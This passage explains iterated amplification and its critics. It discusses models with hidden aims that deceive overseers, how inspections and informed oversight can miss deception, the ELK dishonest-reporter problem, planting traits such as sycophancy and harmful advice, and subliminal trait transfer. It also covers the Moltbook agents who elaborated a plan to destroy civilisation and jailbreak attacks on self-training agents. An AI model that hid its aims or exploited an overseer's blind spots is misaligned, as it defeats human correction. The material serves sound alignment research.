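Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the most detailed objections to the proposal in 2018, and Christiano replied to them point by point. Yudkowsky regards imitation as the proposal's most interesting idea because it could solve a problem with rewards. Suppose a developer asks for a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. It is easy to check that the program solves them, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send out phone signals. A reward for solved cubes doesn't penalise such hidden behaviour, but an exact imitation of a trustworthy programmer wouldn't include it in the program.

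But exact imitation can be harder than outperforming the original. Yudkowsky points out that it would be easier to build a program that beats Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Go master, than one whose games scholars couldn't tell from his. Similarly, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pen and paper. A model would have to be extremely capable to imitate people perfectly, so a realistic model will imitate them imperfectly, and its safety depends on how it differs from them. A model that behaved exactly like a trustworthy but slightly less intelligent person would probably be safe, but one that only had to convince judges it was human could do anything the judges wouldn't notice.

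Christiano agrees that perfect imitation is implausible and says he doesn't rely on it. He wants to add informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer can see enough of a weaker model's internal workings to tell when an action has a hidden purpose. For example, developers might train part of the same network to explain what the rest is doing. He also wants methods for finding situations in which a model would behave very badly, or for showing that there are none. If both work, an imperfect imitation could make many mistakes without pursuing a harmful aim.

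This reply answers the objection but loses much of what made imitation attractive. Safety now depends on two further methods, both of which Christiano considers hard problems. He wrote that he would largely give up hope for the approach if someone convinced him that either was impossible.

### Whether trustworthy parts make a trustworthy whole

Yudkowsky's next objection uses the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who speaks only English follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The system as a whole converses in Chinese, but the person doesn't know what it is saying, so if it is ordering dinner, the person can't influence the order. In the same way, thousands of honest people who each handle a fragment of a problem might carry out a plan that none of them understands, and their honesty wouldn't help make the plan good.

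Yudkowsky's test case is Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He imagines a series of people who each work for one day, starting with only arithmetic and able to learn algebra by the evening. He doesn't see how they could invent the method unless they were blindly operating a larger machine, in which case they couldn't tell whether the machine was using it for good or harm.

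Christiano replies that he never claimed aligned parts always make an aligned whole. In his view, misalignment comes from particular pressures, such as a search for whatever earns the highest rating, so the task is to combine copies in ways that improve the answer without introducing such a pressure. He accepts that well-meaning people could introduce one anyway. He thinks the remaining disagreement is about how far people can split up intellectual work, and hoped experiments on simple tasks would help settle it.

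Later experiments partly support each of them. Splitting tasks into subtasks has worked well in some cases, but when GPT-5-mini wrote subtasks without any questions about deception, the result was close to what Yudkowsky predicted.

Yudkowsky also questions the comparison with AlphaGo. A Go network might choose slightly better moves when it runs for longer, and developers could train it to imitate those longer runs. But without the results of finished games, he argues, this training can only bring it closer to the moves it would settle on if it ran indefinitely, which may be wrong. Christiano agrees that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expects that people would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter.

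Armstrong shows how an ordinary decision by $H$ could introduce the kind of pressure that Christiano wants to avoid. Suppose $H$ asks several copies for a plan and accepts the one that looks best. Distillation then favours plans that look good to $H$, whether or not they are good. A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this could go wrong. Suppose 2% of a model's plans are misleading but very persuasive. $H$ compares eight plans, rejects a share $c$ of the misleading ones, and chooses a misleading plan whenever at least one gets through. If the next model imitates these choices perfectly, its share of misleading plans is

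$$p_{n+1} = 1 - \big(1 - (1-c)\,p_n\big)^8$$

| Misleading plans that $H$ catches | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 15% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 2% | 3.2% | 4.9% | 7.6% |
| 90% | 2% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

When the share of misleading plans is small, each round multiplies it by about $8(1-c)$, so it shrinks only if $H$ catches more than seven out of eight of them. Comparing more plans raises the fraction $H$ has to catch. The catch rate would probably also fall over time, since the misleading plans that reach the training data are the ones $H$ missed. The table shows why a loop that selects answers needs a good overseer even if the distillation step is pure imitation.

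### Whether the learner brings aims of its own

Yudkowsky's most serious objection is that training a network to imitate people might produce one that has its own aims and imitates people only because doing so serves those aims. Evolution similarly selected people for reproduction, but they developed their own aims and often act in ways that hinder reproduction. He thinks this outcome becomes unavoidable once a network is powerful enough to predict complicated human judgements. If he is right, developers would need to trust a dangerous system before they could run the first round.

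Christiano replies that the first round needs only a model less capable than a person, similar to those that existed at the time. He says anyone who thinks the induction fails at the start should be able to name something such a model can't do safely. This was a reasonable reply in 2018, when $X$ started out answering at random. It is weaker for a modern language model, which begins the loop with many abilities it didn't learn from its overseer.

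Yudkowsky and Christiano had also discussed training a million different predictors of human behaviour. Whenever the predictors disagreed, developers would ask a real person and discard those that were wrong. Yudkowsky objected that this could take a million times as much computation as training one predictor. He also argued that a hostile predictor could deceive in only a few messages out of an enormous number, so finding it might take millions of days of human work. Christiano agreed about the computation, adding that even a tenfold slowdown would leave the approach almost hopeless against faster competitors. He guessed that a better method would need only a small, fixed number of human samples per bad predictor. But he had become pessimistic about large groups of predictors for other reasons, and preferred verification and tools for looking inside networks.

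Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme couldn't produce a powerful aligned AI unless its developers already had an aligned superintelligence, though he still recommended funding Christiano's work. Christiano accepted most of the objections as real difficulties but thought other approaches faced them too.

Hubinger's 2020 analysis separates two questions that this exchange often conflates. Outer alignment is about whether people would like a model that really pursued the training objective. For imitative amplification, this depends on whether HCH, the ideal tree of people, would behave well. Inner alignment is about whether training produces a network that pursues the objective at all. A perfectly trustworthy tree doesn't help if the network trained to imitate it has a different aim and behaves well only until it has an opportunity to act on that aim.

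Hubinger considers having a person inspect the model for signs of deception each time developers update the copy that answers subquestions. The person uses the model's help and tools for looking inside the network, and tries inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. The overseer is always at least as strong as any system the model has learned to imitate. However, the model can become stronger than that system by finding a more efficient way to produce the same answers, which Hubinger says it has to do for training to be practical. Even a stronger overseer might fail if deception is easier to hide than to find. The inspections also have to be frequent, because a model that is already deceptive may start hiding the evidence.

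Testing for myopia might be easier. In Hubinger's sense, a myopic model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as how close it is to HCH's answer, without considering its consequences. Such a model has no reason to deceive anyone for a later benefit. A model that isn't myopic might, for example, oversimplify its answers to make their reader easier to predict.

Developers could also train directly on what the inspections find. Hubinger calls this relaxed adversarial training, and its loss has roughly the form

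$$L = L_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda\,\hat{P}(\text{catastrophe})$$

where the amplified overseer estimates the probability of catastrophic behaviour and $\lambda$ sets how much that estimate counts. This could stop deception from developing in the first place. But if the overseer's estimate has blind spots, training will also push the model towards them, as it does with any faulty reward.

### What an amplified overseer can miss

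Christiano, Cotra and Mark Xu examined the problem of informed oversight in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief might steal the diamond and place a picture of it in front of a camera. The footage would look normal, but the network might have represented the theft internally to predict that footage.

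The developers want to train a "reporter", an added part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it on cases where people know the answer. A reporter that honestly translates the network's internal information would do well on these cases, but so would one that predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. The two give different answers only when people are mistaken, and nobody can supply a correct training label for those cases.

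Amplification helps people judge more cases correctly by giving them AI assistants to examine the evidence. But the dishonest reporter can then predict what the assisted person would believe. The problem remains if the network has learned something that even an assisted person can't work out. Christiano, Cotra and Xu think this could happen because training might discover useful concepts more efficiently than people can through science, even with AI help.

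This argument comes from a deliberate search for the worst case, so it gives a reason to think the method could fail but doesn't establish that it usually would. The risk also depends on where the loop starts. If $X$ begins with random parameters and learns only from amplified answers, it has less opportunity to acquire information that the amplified system lacks. A language model already trained on trillions of tokens may have such information from the first round.

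### Copying a planted trait

Hidden aims are hard to test for directly, but researchers can seed a model with a known trait and see how repeated imitation changes it. Roe and colleagues, whose comparison of restarting and continuing was described earlier, used seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy (excessive agreement with users), cynicism about human nature, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and a tendency to give harmful advice, such as investing a whole bonus in one startup. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each response showed the trait on a 100-point scale. The researchers counted a trait as growing if, in the fourth round or later, its score was at least 15 points above the first seeded model's.

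In one set of experiments, the models wrote free-form documents, and each new model trained on its predecessor's. Across 270 trials covering three of the traits, including harmful advice, the trait grew in only 12. Growth was also rare when the models answered questions, and small changes could remove it. Optimism grew in a run that started from 24 examples, but with 26 it fell almost to zero by the sixth round.

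The researchers also used new random seeds to repeat some of the question-answering runs in which a trait had grown. When they started from the same seeded model, optimism grew in none of ten repeats and sycophancy in five of ten. When they retrained the seeded model as well, the traits almost never grew again. With enough data, bliss held steady for at least 20 rounds.

When traits did grow under imitation, the text usually became incoherent. One model scored close to the maximum for optimism by writing little except lucky emojis, which any developer would notice. Preference training was more worrying because, in runs that continued from the previous model, some traits rose to an extreme level while GPT-4o-mini still rated the text as fairly coherent, although the sentences became much shorter. When each round restarted from the original model, traits grew in only one configuration, which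 combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and they stopped growing after the second round.

Small unwanted traits mostly didn't compound when models imitated their predecessors, which is encouraging for the distillation step and supports choosing imitation over rewards. Roe and colleagues single out sycophancy as a likely problem under repeated preference training, because users often prefer answers that agree with them.

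A desirable trait could also fade in this way. In the imitation experiments, each round restarted from the original model, so only the training text could carry a planted trait from one round to the next. If a model respects the overseer's wishes only because of examples in the first round, that respect may weaken unless the overseer keeps supplying new examples. Good behaviour that the original model already had should be safer.

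The experiments used small datasets, single-turn prompts and only 12 test questions per trait. A trait that appeared only in unusual situations could easily go undetected. The traits were also visible in the training text, so a person or program could have filtered them out.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Filtering may not be enough. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through text that has nothing to do with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the experiment in four steps:

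1. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
2. The teacher responds to unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers.
3. The researchers fine-tune a student model on these responses, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal. If it answers "cat" more often than before, the trait has passed to it.

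A short calculation shows how this can happen when both models start with the same parameters $\theta$. Suppose the teacher's trait comes from a small change $\delta$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the model's output on some question, meaning how much the output changes with each parameter. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $g \cdot \delta$. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters by

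$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(g \cdot \delta)\,g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta\theta \cdot \delta = \eta\,(g \cdot \delta)^2 \ge 0$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The student never moves away from the teacher along $\delta$, whatever the question is about. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the teacher's love of cats consists of adding 1 to the second. If a question about numbers has the gradient (1, 0.5), then $g \cdot \delta$ is 0.5, and the student moves in the direction (0.5, 0.25). Training on numbers has pushed the "cat" parameter towards the teacher's.

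The theoretical guarantee for subliminal learning holds for one small training step, but *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the theory doesn't guarantee the same gradient alignment over many steps. It also warns that misalignment could pass between generations of models even if the training data contain nothing harmful. Iterated amplification seems exposed to this risk because its teacher and student usually come from the same model, and researchers observe the effect most consistently in that case.

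How easily it happens is disputed. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original parameters $W_0$ unchanged and trains two small matrices, $A$ and $B$:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how complex the change can be, and $\alpha$ sets its size. The researchers trained a student, Qwen2.5-7B, on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher model that favored a particular animal. For wolves, they varied the rank and the system prompt, a standing instruction that, for example, identifies the model as Qwen or ChatGPT. The table shows how often the student's answers about animals mentioned wolves after training. Before training, the rate was 8.9%.

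| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 18.8% | 19.9% | 15.5% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and when the prompt stayed the same, and it disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the parameters. They conclude that it is too fragile to be a reliable way of transmitting traits. But a test could also miss the effect, as the bottom half of the table shows. A developer who tested the student only with the Qwen prompt would have found that it almost never mentioned wolves, though it mentioned them in nearly every answer with the ChatGPT prompt.

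Other experiments contradict the claim that LoRA is the cause. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites work that found the effect at every rank after tuning the learning rate and the amount of data. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the effect requires neither LoRA nor a teacher and student with the same initial parameters, training data or architecture. The calculation above therefore can't be the whole explanation. However, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the main result but found no effect in one model, Ministral. The effect seems real and not limited to one training method, but its size depends heavily on the model, the task and the trait.

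A love of wolves is also much simpler than a hidden plan. According to *Subliminal Steering*, when misalignment has passed between models this way, the student has become somewhat worse in general without acquiring a specific aim.

Removing the signal would be difficult. Nief and colleagues cite a study that eliminated the effect by leaving out the tokens on which teacher and student predicted differently. In iterated amplification, however, those tokens also contain the improvements the student is supposed to learn.

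### Groups of agents without outside correction

Iterated amplification keeps a person involved in every round. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, studied what happens without one. They argue that a group of AI agents can't keep improving itself, remain completely isolated and stay as safe as it was at the start. They measure the loss of safety by the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, P_t)$, where $\pi^*$ gives the ideal probability of each output $z$ by human standards, and $P_t$ gives the group's probabilities in round $t$. If no information about $\pi^*$ enters after the start, the data-processing inequality implies that the models' parameters $\Theta$ can keep or lose such information but never gain any:

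$$I(\pi^*; \Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*; \Theta_t)$$

Safe behaviours are lost because each round's data is a finite sample, just as rare words are lost in model collapse. Wang and colleagues assume that a safe behaviour becomes less likely if it is missing from a round's data.

This proof does not justify the word "impossible". The inequality allows the information to stay the same, and the decline depends on safe behaviours first becoming rare. But that could easily happen in practice. A model that refuses 99% of dangerous requests will never produce a refusal to train on if the loop contains only maths problems.

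Wang and colleagues tested two kinds of closed system for 20 rounds, both using Qwen3-8B. In one, a questioner and a solver trained each other by reinforcement learning. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in a memory. After each round, the researchers used an automatic attack to try to make the models answer 50 harmful requests, and tested the models' truthfulness on 817 questions.

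With reinforcement learning, the attacks succeeded more often over time, the responses' average harmfulness rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and truthfulness fell. In the memory system, resistance to attacks declined more slowly but truthfulness fell more sharply, possibly because the summaries repeated and reinforced earlier mistakes.

These results are consistent with the theory, but they don't show that isolation caused the decline. A starting score of 3.6 means the model was already easy to attack, and further training can weaken refusals even on harmless data from people. A comparison with a similar system that received outside correction would have been much more informative.

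The paper also describes conversations on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In one, an agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism and others joined it. In another, agents added details to a plan to destroy human civilisation instead of objecting. These are selected examples of agents influencing each other in conversation, so they provide little evidence about what happens when developers train a model on its own answers for many rounds.

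Wang and colleagues suggest having rules or people check the data before each update, comparing the agents with the original model every few rounds, and returning to an earlier checkpoint if the agents have drifted too far. They also suggest adding outside data. In iterated amplification, $H$ already provides some outside correction, but in the 2018 experiment, $H'$, the model trained to predict $H$, handled most of the questions. If $H'$ learns to split questions well but not to notice when an answer goes against what $H$ wants, most of the training data will reach $X$ without being checked against what $H$ wants.

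The experiments on planted traits, subliminal learning and isolated agents did not test this possibility, because no person directed the amplification. A direct test would plant a trait such as sycophancy in $X$, run the 2018 procedure with real people as $H$, and compare the result with plain imitation over the same number of rounds. If the trait faded faster with $H$ and $H'$ involved, that would be evidence that amplification can correct errors in the overseer's favour. A second trait that appears only in rare situations would be worth including, since $H$ would have few chances to notice it.
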